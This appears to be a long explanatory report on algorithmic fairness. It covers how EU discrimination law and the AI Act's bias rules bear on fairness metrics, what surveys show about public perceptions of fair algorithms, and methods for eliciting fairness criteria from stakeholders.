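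People disadvantaged by a combination of grounds also have difficulty establishing discrimination. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris was already over 60 when Irish law first recognised his partnership with another man, so he could never have met the condition. The Court found no discrimination on the basis of age or sexual orientation alone, and held that there could therefore be none on the two grounds combined. A claim by the black women in the New York hiring example might fail in the same way, because the large disparity appeared only for the combination of sex and race.

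Software can also sort people into groups that legislators did not anticipate. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system may disadvantage people through attributes outside the protected list, and that people who never receive a job advertisement don't know that they missed it. A developer who tests only the legally protected groups can therefore comply with the law and still build a system that treats some people badly.

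### Judging disparity case by case

No directive states how large a disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith*, a British rule allowed workers to claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought the difference did not appear considerable. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule, although women were 38% more likely than men to fall short of the two years. The British judges who then decided the case did find a considerable disparity, partly because it had lasted for years, but they accepted the government's justification.

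Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell based their argument in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) on such cases. European judges decide for each case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, how large a gap matters and what evidence to accept. They follow no consistent rule that an engineer could program. A company that fixed the answers in code would be making choices that the law leaves to judges. Weerts and colleagues call this case-by-case approach "contextual equality", a term they take from the same three scholars.

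An opinion in *YS v NK* illustrates how context can affect whether a disparity counts as a disadvantage. An Austrian measure cut unusually large pensions, and most of the people affected were men. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, saw no particular disadvantage to men because the imbalance merely reflected their higher earnings and larger share of management jobs. A metric that compares men and women symmetrically would show the same disparity if the measure had mostly affected women.

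### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell did not conclude that statistics are useless. Judges and victims can often recognise discrimination by a human manager, but discrimination by an algorithm is harder to see, so they wanted courts to receive the same basic figures in every case. The figure they proposed is conditional demographic disparity. Its starting point is the demographic disparity (DD), which for women applying to a university is

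DD = (women's share of the rejected) − (women's share of the admitted)

A positive result means that there are proportionally more women among the rejected than among the admitted. The analyst then calculates DD separately within groups of applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as the department they applied to. To get a single number, the analyst can average the results, weighting each department by its number of applicants. If nᵢ of the n applicants chose department i, and DDᵢ is the disparity there, then

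CDD = Σ (nᵢ/n) × DDᵢ

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women among the rejected | Women among the admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Psychology | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole university | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 56% | 40% |

DD is 16 percentage points across the whole university but zero within each department, so CDD is also zero. The pattern is the same as at Berkeley.

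Averaging can hide disparities that cancel out. If two departments each have 50 male and 50 female applicants, one might admit 30 men and 20 women while the other admits 20 men and 30 women. DD is then +20 points in the first department and −20 in the second, so CDD is zero, though women rejected by the first department may have good reason to complain. An analyst should report each department's figure as well as the average.

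Choosing the condition is a bigger problem. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, an analyst could have compared part-time women only with part-time men and full-time women only with full-time men. The disparity would have vanished because Bilka applied the same pension rule to both sexes within each group, yet the Court considered the rule suspect. Comparing people of the same height would have hidden the problem in *Kalliri* too. A condition makes legal sense only if a court would accept it as a justification, which is often the main point in dispute. In the university example, someone might ask why psychology has so few places.

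CDD is most defensible when used as its inventors intended, as evidence for a judge to weigh rather than a verdict. For instance, a bank could show its disparity with and without conditioning on income, and the two sides could then argue whether income is a fair basis for comparison.

Weerts and colleagues agree that the law is contextual, and go further by doubting what any metric can establish. They argue that no fixed set of rules and exceptions leads from the facts to a legal result. The law's interpretation changes with society, and its several purposes may require identical treatment in one case and accommodation of differences in another. They also find that the Court seldom relies on statistics, so it would be hard to extract a threshold from its judgments. They want developers to ask why a distribution of benefits and burdens is right in its context, and who should bear the consequences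 of inequality. This is good advice, but an engineer who follows it still has to choose a number, and the paper gives no procedure for doing so.

To test whether metrics could still help, Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained classifiers on three well-known datasets with demographic parity as a constraint, then examined the results with CDD. The method performed differently on each dataset, and the team concluded that whether an AI-assisted decision is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. They call these results preliminary. The datasets cover American defendants, incomes and law students, so the experiments can't show whether a European court would find CDD persuasive.

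European law therefore gives developers a partial list of groups to protect and a strict test of the reasons offered for a disparity. It is less useful for choosing which outcome to measure, and it sets no general limit on how large a disparity can be.

### Do error-rate metrics preserve bias?

In a companion paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided fairness metrics into those that preserve bias and those that can help to change it. They call a metric bias-preserving if a system that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it. Suppose an employer hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally able women. A model that reproduces these decisions makes no errors when measured against the records, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity because it selects men at a higher rate.

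They argue that EU equality law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, so firms should have to justify using a bias-preserving metric. Weerts and colleagues similarly observe that anyone who uses equalized odds to distribute a benefit assumes "the status quo is acceptable".

This argument is strong when the records contain past human decisions, as in hiring, but weaker when they contain events that matter in themselves, such as loan defaults. A default harms the borrower even if an unjust labour market led to it, which was the problem with the random loans. Equalized odds can also expose a system that worsens an existing inequality by refusing reliable borrowers in one group more often than in another, so calling the metric bias-preserving understates its usefulness.

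Another objection comes from *YS v NK*, where the Advocate General thought that a measure needs less justification if it does not worsen existing economic inequality. This suggests that the law is stricter about adding to inequality than about leaving it in place. But that case involved a disadvantage to men, who were better off on average. The rules used by Bilka and the Greek police were still open to challenge, even though Bilka had not caused women to work part time and the police had not caused women to be shorter. A firm would take a risk by relying on the Advocate General's reasoning to defend a system that passes on a disadvantage to women or an ethnic minority.

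The metrics that could change the status quo also have legal problems. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by hiring fewer men and no more women, but such levelling down conflicts with the Court's case law. In *Cresco*, where only some workers received a religious holiday, the Court held that an employer had to extend the benefit to the others and could not simply withdraw it. Employers could also set a lower cut-off for women, but the Court has allowed only flexible quotas, not automatic ones. Weerts and colleagues compare designing a lawful correction to walking a tightrope.

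### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI systems. Its main duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, and its strictest rules apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk. The loan complaint would therefore fall under both the Act and equality law.

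Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. It also covers assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In the care programme, the provider would therefore have had to address the assumption that cost represents need. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*), and as complete and free of errors as possible.

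Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or tolerance. Even the term "fairness" has no clear legal meaning in EU rules on AI, according to a paper presented in *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

A bank can't compare approval rates by ethnic origin without data on its applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers use such data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment also gives this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and extends it to other AI systems, but does not oblige anyone it newly covers to look for bias.

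The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules apply to systems already on the market on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

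### The draft bias standard

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026 only a standard on quality management was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but they have a strong reason to. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

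The standard on bias, prEN 18283, defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and mitigating bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) explains its main requirements in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter. They must choose and justify a metric for each risk, and fix their tolerances before testing. They record these decisions in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. According to the draft, no system can optimise all the metrics at once.

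An entry in the lender's profile might state a complete fairness criterion by naming an ethnic minority as the group at risk, wrongful refusal as the risk, equal opportunity as the metric and five percentage points as the tolerance. Having to set the tolerance first would prevent the lender from finding a gap of 12 points and then declaring 15 acceptable. But a lender that knows how its previous system performed could still choose a tolerance it expects to meet.

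The Charter's list is a useful starting point because it includes grounds, such as property and social origin, that the directives omit. Other parts of the draft give companies more discretion. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, states that the scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". According to Napolitano, providers must test the data and the system's output but are only advised to test real-world outcomes. A lender could therefore pass without checking whether its loan officers override the system more often for one group.

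Napolitano's main criticism is that the people affected do not see these choices. A rejected job applicant may have some rights to an explanation, but applicants have no right to learn in advance which metric the provider chose and why, what biases it found, or how large a gap it accepts. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare will also assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

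The criticism seems right about individuals, but the profile will not be completely secret. The 2026 amendment lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain the documentation they need from the authorities supervising the AI Act, so an equality body could find out what tolerance a lender chose. But it would first need a reason to look, and people who can't see how a system treats them are unlikely to give it one.

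Outsiders also struggle to follow how the standards are developed. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a complainant had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the joint CEN-CENELEC committee and for the minutes of one of its working groups. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

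### Facebook's job advertisements

Two equality bodies have already applied discrimination law to a large AI system. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by sex in deciding who saw job advertisements. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. The advertisements did not target either sex, but Napolitano reports that in France Facebook showed those for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6%.

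Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. It had told the regulator that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

The comparison with magazines has some force, since advertisers have always tried to reach likely customers. But anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman who wants to be a mechanic can't choose to see an advertisement she doesn't know exists. Meta's defence also amounts to a claim about conditional disparity: men and women with the same predicted interest see the same advertisements. Even if this is true, predicted interest may be no better a condition than part-time work was in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, because people's past behaviour reflects a labour market in which most preschool teachers are women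 and most mechanics are men. Reaching interested people is probably a legitimate aim, but Meta would still have to show that it could not do so with a more gender-balanced audience.

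## Surveys and experiments on what people judge fair

The draft EU standard lets a lender choose its own fairness metric if it can justify the choice. A lender might try to justify its choice by showing that the public agrees with it. Since about 2017, researchers have studied public opinion on fairness by describing an algorithm's decisions to people and asking how fair the decisions are.

### Three early answers

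Three early experiments recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and each found support for a different fairness rule. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) asked about loans. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) asked about predictions of crime and skin cancer. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) asked about bail.

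| | Saxena and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues | Harrison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200, then another 1,800 | 100 for crime, 100 for cancer | 502 |
| Task | Rate three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants | Say which of two algorithms is more discriminatory, up to 20 times | Compare two models for granting bail |
| Options | Everything to the better repayer, an equal split, or a split in proportion to repayment rates | Demographic parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity or equal false negative rates | Two of these: equal accuracy, equal false positive rates, equal bail rates, ignoring race |
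| Main result | People favoured the proportional split | Demographic parity matched 80% of people for crime and 73% for cancer | 54–57% preferred equal false positive rates and 15–18% equal accuracy |

In the loan experiment, a proportional split between applicants with repayment rates of 70% and 40% gives the first 70/(70 + 40) of the money, about $31,800, and the second about $18,200. In the first study, participants rated a proportional split fairer than an equal split at every pair of rates, and fairer than giving everything to the better repayer unless the rates were very far apart. The second study also stated each applicant's race. When the rates were far apart, participants rated giving everything to the better repayer fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was black. None of the rules can match this judgment, because race doesn't affect the split under any of them once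 the repayment rates are known.

The proportional split was always the middle option, so some people may have picked it as a compromise. The experiment also compared two individuals, so it provides little evidence about whether people judge differences in approval rates or error rates across groups to be fair.

Srivastava and colleagues inferred a metric from people's choices rather than asking them to name one. Each screen showed ten people, each person's actual outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. As a simplified example, suppose four of five defendants in Group A and two of five in Group B reoffend.

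| | Flagged in Group A | Flagged in Group B | Reoffenders missed in Group A | Reoffenders missed in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Second algorithm | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

Each algorithm makes one mistake in each group. Someone who wants demographic parity will probably call the first algorithm more discriminatory. Someone who wants equal false negative rates, meaning that the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, will probably choose the second. If people who want demographic parity would choose the first algorithm 70% of the time, and people who want equal false negative rates only 40%, then choosing it multiplies the odds of demographic parity over equal false negative rates by 1.75. The software starts with all four metrics equally likely, updates the probabilities after each answer, and picks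 the most informative of 9,262 possible screens to show next. About 20 screens are usually enough, compared with at least 600 if it picked them at random.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that most people would want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer, but both predictions were wrong.

Harrison and colleagues showed people graphs of two imperfect models. Among defendants who would have turned up for trial, the first model wrongly denied bail to 35% of each racial group, but it was right about 79% of all defendants in one group and only 53% in the other. The second was right about 61% of each group, but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other. More than half preferred the first model, but only about 40 people saw each version, and many were unsure. In nine of the 12 versions, neither model had a statistically significant lead,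 and at least 24% of participants favoured each model.

Participants also distinguished bias from unfairness. One considered a model unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of each group, but only "somewhat fair" because that error rate was so high. To address this objection, a criterion would need to limit the error rate itself as well as the difference between groups.

### Why the answers differ

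The subject matter can't fully explain the disagreement, since two of the teams asked about criminal defendants. Their results differ partly because they offered different options. The main test by Srivastava and colleagues did not include equal false positive rates, which did best in the bail experiment. When they replaced demographic parity with other metrics, including equal false positive rates, they couldn't confidently match most people to any metric. Harrison and colleagues compared equal false positive rates with equal bail rates, which amounts to demographic parity. They found a significant preference only in the version where white defendants were at a disadvantage, with participants favoring equal false positive rates by 47% to 16%.

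The presentation probably mattered too. When ten individual cases are on the screen, people can easily count how many in each group an algorithm flags. Comparing error rates takes more work, because they must first pick out those who did or did not reoffend. Harrison and colleagues did this calculation for their participants, and described a false positive as a defendant "mistakenly denied bail", which makes it sound unjust. Srivastava and colleagues tried showing calculated metrics to 20 people per scenario. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 people for crime, but only 9 for cancer, which the paper incorrectly calls a majority.

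The stakes can also change what people choose. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues described an algorithm that was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, another that was right for 86% of each, and a third in between. People gave more weight to overall accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. Choosing the equal algorithm meant accepting lower accuracy for both women and men, which is the levelling down that philosophers object to.

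Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) describe an experiment on shortlisting job candidates in which people judged equal opportunity and equalized odds fairer than demographic parity. In their own experiment, 109 science and engineering students in Zurich chose a metric for an employment agency that offers job coaching. About half picked directly from four metrics. The rest first decided who benefits from coaching, and whether everyone deserves that benefit or only people who would go on to find a job. Their answers to these questions, which are similar to those Baumann and colleagues ask, determined the metric.

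Of the 55 students who were asked these questions, 31 chose equal opportunity, compared with 17 of the 54 who were not. But three of the six possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so students answering at random would have chosen it about half the time. Kandul and colleagues conclude that ethical guidance helps people make more informed choices. Their results show that the questions changed the choices, but not that students understood the issue better.

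Asking people for one best metric may also be a mistake. *I think this is fair*, a study of credit rating, offered its 26 participants eight metrics. Individual fairness was popular, but at least 20 participants used different metrics for different attributes.

### Equal treatment or priority for disadvantaged groups

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described an algorithm to 1,193 people in the United States without using metrics. About half read about hiring and half about bail. A "fair" algorithm treated similar people alike whatever their group. An "affirmative" one gave priority to groups that had suffered discrimination, and a "discriminatory" one gave priority to groups that had historically been favoured. The descriptions did not use these labels or name any groups. Some participants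 read a version that left out how the algorithm treated groups.

People across the political spectrum liked the fair algorithm, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. In bail, the clearest division was by race, and white participants rated the affirmative algorithm lower than other participants did. Some participants first read an explanation of past discrimination, but this made no significant difference. Lima and colleagues think people disagree partly because they have different ideas of who is marginalised. In the bail study, white participants were less likely to name racial minorities as marginalised.

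The agreement about the fair algorithm doesn't help an engineer much. A system can treat people with similar qualifications equally and still fail demographic parity. People who want equal treatment may also disagree about which qualifications should count, for example whether a lender should consider repaid informal loans.

### When groups differ in the data

People may also change their minds about equality when they learn that outcomes for one group are harder to predict. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an imaginary hospital that predicts cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A is right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on patients of Race B is right 78% of the time. Participants rated three possible final systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race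 A and 78% for Race B.

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the models' accuracy differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. This is odd because a system with 88% accuracy for both races would help Race B without harming Race A. Participants may have doubted that such a system was possible or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, treated the separate models as a baseline. Their preference for keeping the gap was weaker when the alternative was 88% for both races than when it was 83% for both.

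The apparent cause of the gap also mattered. Participants' preference for keeping the gap was less clear when the race with better predictions also had more training data, which could explain the gap. They seem to have been asking whether it reflected a real difference between patients or a fault in the records, and Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions differ on this question.

This evidence is narrow. The researchers recruited people with some knowledge of machine learning, and only 85 of the 380 who started the survey finished it and passed the quality checks. The paper concludes that people's judgements may conflict with metrics such as equal error rates. But the survey varied only accuracy, so it doesn't show that people would accept a higher rate of wrongful refusals for one group.

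### How much people understand

People's preference for a metric is hard to interpret if they don't understand the metric. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules, based on demographic parity, equalized odds and two versions of equal opportunity, and asked questions such as whether the rule always allows a manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The average score was 53%. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school, after controlling for which rule they saw.

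The hardest rule required equal false negative rates, meaning that the manager turns down the same share of qualified men and qualified women. This rule is mathematically the same as equal opportunity in the loan example. Scores were 11 points lower for it than for demographic parity. The wording may partly explain the gap, since several participants couldn't see why a manager would turn down qualified people at all. The comparison is also uncertain because Saha and colleagues discarded five of the nine questions about this rule after finding the answers inconsistent.

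Participants' confidence in applying a rule was unrelated to their scores. People who understood the rules better liked them slightly less (correlation −0.11). Some said they had answered partly from their own ideas of fairness instead of the given rule. A survey might therefore record support for a formula when people support something else.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested FairAware, a dashboard that displays the fairness of a system for suggesting vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows four metrics and combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user can change. The participants, 35 human-resources staff and 35 job seekers, worked with artificial data into which the researchers had built known biases.

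Each participant chose an attribute, such as age, and looked for the most disadvantaged group. Of the 70 participants, 42 found it, 14 gave unclear answers, often naming "gender" instead of women or men, and 14 were wrong. Yet the median score on a test of understanding was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. These scores did not predict who found the right group, but the time people spent on the task did. The dashboard shows which groups score worst on the metrics, so someone can find them without knowing what the metrics measure.

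The human-resources staff did no better than the job seekers. People's belief that they understood the tool correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). Most of the marks concerned the dashboard's overall score, and only 16% were for questions explicitly about metric definitions, so the low scores don't mean that participants knew almost nothing about the metrics. Specialists can make mistakes too. The paper gives the belief that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair as an example of a misunderstanding, although by its own definition low ratios suggest discrimination.

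Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension checks into such tools and suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the metrics. The checks are a good idea, but weighting opinions this way could reduce the influence of people with less education, who may have the most to lose from a bad system. It would be safer to treat a wrong answer as a sign that someone needs a better explanation.

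A longer explanation can change people's views without making them agree more. In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour of lecture and discussion. Of these, 92% said at least one of their opinions had changed, though usually slightly. On a seven-point scale, average support for using algorithms instead of judges to predict reoffending rose from 3.6 to 4.6 among men and from 2.8 to 3.9 among women.

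Much of the lecture was about the conflict between fairness metrics in the COMPAS dispute, but students' opinions on whether COMPAS was unfair barely changed. After the lecture, students disagreed more about whether a course recommender should use gender if this steered women away from science. Pierson gave the lecture, and there was no comparison group, so some of the changes may reflect how the lecture presented the issues. For example, it described transparency as a principle that academics generally accept, and students then became more opposed to secret algorithms.

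### When the affected group is a minority

Even if everyone understood the metrics, popularity alone would not justify making one of them the criterion. There are still good reasons to consult the public. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a theory of fairness can do good only if it reflects people's sense of justice. Engineers are also unrepresentative of the public. In a separate survey of 573 people, Pierson found that 41% of men and 29% of women rated using gender in the course recommender at least 4 out of 7. A mostly male team might therefore design it differently from a mixed one.

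A majority can also outvote the people a system harms. Suppose the bank asks 1,000 customers about a proposed criterion, 850 from Group A and 150 from Group B. If 40% of Group A and 80% of Group B support the criterion, it gets 460 votes and loses. If the bank gives each group equal weight, the criterion wins with 60% support, and the survey can't show which way of counting is right.

In the bail study by Lima and colleagues, the average ratings hid a difference between racial groups. About two-thirds of the participants were white, and the whole sample rated the affirmative algorithm, on average, about as badly as the discriminatory one. Participants from racial minorities liked the affirmative algorithm more.

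Pierson points out that disadvantaged groups can vote against politicians who harm them, but often have no such recourse against an algorithm. Discrimination law offers some protection, because a European court is unlikely to accept most customers' approval as an objective justification.

The affected group should not decide alone, because its members may disagree and the system's mistakes may harm other people, such as the victims of a crime that detention would have prevented. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favoured them. This self-interest can also influence the majority. If most people, including most of Group B, reject a criterion, a bank should take that seriously. But it should not use a majority made up mainly of Group A to dismiss an objection that most of Group B shares.

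Most of these experiments can't show what affected people think, because few affected people took part. Only about a dozen of the 100 participants in each of Srivastava and colleagues' scenarios were African-American, and the researchers did not specifically recruit people who had been through the courts. This could matter, because Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions influence which information people consider fair to use. An oversight body balanced only by race and sex could still lack people with relevant experience.

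### What a lender could learn from a survey

A survey could help the bank decide which outcomes matter, for instance by asking whether applicants worry more about wrongful refusals or about loans they can't repay. The bank should recruit enough people from Group B that it can report their answers separately, and check that everyone understands the questions. It could also present the same choice as a written rule, as a pair of rates and as individual cases. If people's preferences changed with the format, the bank would have little reason to base its criterion on the answers to any one format.

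Surveys are less useful for deciding who is affected, since researchers usually choose the groups before asking anyone. Surveys also can't establish facts about the context, such as whether the repayment records are accurate. A survey could ask people how large a gap they would tolerate, but the experiments with hundreds of participants didn't. The bail experiment compared a gap of 21 points in false positive rates with a gap of 26 points in accuracy. People who object to a 21-point gap in false positive rates might not mind a gap of two points.

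A survey can also miss people's main objection if it asks only about metrics. Harrison and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a human judge to either model they had seen. In eight of the 12 versions, most said yes, often because a judge could consider each case individually.

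## Algorithms that learn a criterion from people's judgments

Many people find it easier to judge a specific case than to choose between metrics in a survey, which requires them to judge formulas. Someone who has never heard of equalized odds may still be sure that a bank should not approve Bob and refuse Alice when their records are nearly the same. Some researchers therefore collect judgments about cases and use an algorithm to infer a criterion from them. Srivastava and colleagues did this on a small scale, but their software could only pick one of a few existing metrics. Other methods can produce a criterion that matches no named metric.

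### Comparing pairs of people

Individual fairness requires someone to specify a measure of similarity between people. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, avoid this requirement by asking stakeholders about pairs of people. For each pair, A and B, the stakeholder can say that the model should treat them alike, should treat A at least as well as B, should treat B at least as well as A, or may treat them differently without restriction.

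The stakeholder never has to decide whether A deserves a loan. Getting decisions right is the job of the learner, the program that fits the model to past records. Jung and colleagues defend this by separating fairness from justice. They retell a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest in the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else.

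Each answer limits what the learner may do. Let h(x) be 1 if a model approves person x and 0 if it refuses. The learner may choose at random among several models, so the average, E[h(x)], is x's chance of approval. The learner has to

minimise error(D)

subject to E[h(xᵢ)] − E[h(xⱼ)] ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every ordered pair (i, j)

and Σ wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ / |A| ≤ η

Here D is the mixture of models, and wᵢⱼ is the share of stakeholders who think the model should treat j at least as well as i. A gap of up to γ in two people's chances doesn't count as a violation, and αᵢⱼ is the excess beyond γ. The last line caps the average excess at η, giving more weight to constraints that more stakeholders support. |A| is the number of ordered pairs in the questions.

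Suppose one stakeholder compares four loan applicants. Past records show that Ana and Cara repaid and Ben and Dan defaulted, but the stakeholder doesn't see these outcomes.

| Pair | Answer | Limit on the learner, with η = 0 | Does it cost accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Treat them alike | Their chances differ by at most γ | Yes |
| Ben and Cara | Treat Cara at least as well as Ben | Ben's chance exceeds Cara's by at most γ | No |
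| Cara and Dan | Treat Dan at least as well as Cara | Cara's chance exceeds Dan's by at most γ | Yes |
| Ana and Dan | No restriction | None | No |

Without these limits, the learner could approve Ana and Cara, refuse Ben and Dan, and make no errors. With γ at 0.2, its lowest possible error rate is 40%, which it reaches, for instance, by giving Ana and Cara a 60% chance of approval and Ben and Dan a 40% chance. With γ at zero, the error rate is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. So γ is a tolerance, but the designers set it and don't ask stakeholders how large it should be.

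Jung and colleagues solve the problem as a game between two programs. One proposes a model, the other raises the penalty on the constraints that the model breaks, and they repeat this many times. Jung and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture of models has nearly the lowest error possible under the constraints and breaks them by only a small margin. They also prove that the average violation among new people will be close to the average in the sample if the sample has enough people and pairs. The first proof assumes a subroutine that solves ordinary classification problems perfectly. In practice they used a fast approximation, which settled within about 1,000 rounds. The second proof covers only the average violation, so the violation for a particular pair could still be large.

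In the experiment, 43 undergraduates each looked at 50 random pairs of defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and marked the pairs they thought a model should treat equally. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the police arrested them again. The unconstrained model was wrong about 32% of defendants, and the hardest sets of constraints raised this to 50%. Models generally made more errors when students had marked more pairs (correlation 0.69). But even among students with about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points when γ was 0.3.

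The students produced 1,432 constraints in all. When Jung and colleagues pooled them, the learner could match its unconstrained accuracy while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the difficulty. If so, most of what the students wanted could be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy. But the students were not defendants, and the researchers evaluated the models on the same records they had used to build them. The experiment shows that the method can be carried out and that people's ideas of fairness vary widely, but it gives no reason to change COMPAS.

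*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns the measure of similarity itself from questions about three people at a time. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) uses questions about pairs, as earlier work did.

### Choosing between classifiers

Stakeholders can also compare whole systems. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person has a scoring formula in mind without being able to state it. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, the formula is

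cost = (1 − λ)(a₁FNR + a₂FPR) + λ(b₁|FNR_A − FNR_B| + b₂|FPR_A − FPR_B|)

FNR is the false negative rate, which in lending measures wrongful refusals, and FPR is the false positive rate, which measures wrongful approvals. The weights a₁ and a₂ represent how bad each error is, b₁ and b₂ represent how bad each gap between groups is, and λ represents how much the gaps matter compared with the errors.

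Every answer narrows the range of possible weights. For example, a person who cares only about wrongful refusals might compare two classifiers on two groups with equally many people who would repay. The first classifier wrongly refuses 20% of those people in each group. The second refuses 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B. If λ is the weight on the gap between groups and 1 − λ is the weight on the average rate, the first classifier's penalty is 0.20(1 − λ) and the second's is 0.15(1 − λ) + 0.10λ. Anyone who prefers the first must therefore have a λ above one third. That person also accepts levelling down, because the first classifier is worse for Group A and no better for Group B.

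Hiranandani and colleagues find the weights in three stages. They first compare classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups, so that only a₁ and a₂ can affect the answer. They then give one group an extreme rule, such as approving everybody, which fixes the direction of each gap and lets them work out b₁ and b₂. Finally, they search for λ.

Each search halves an interval. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried one with real people, using the example of cancer diagnosis without dividing patients into groups. Their system flags a patient if the estimated probability of cancer reaches a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how the participant weighs missed cancers against false alarms. These invented figures show the first step of the search for 100 patients, 35 of whom have cancer.

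| Threshold | Cancers missed | False alarms | Cost if a missed cancer is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
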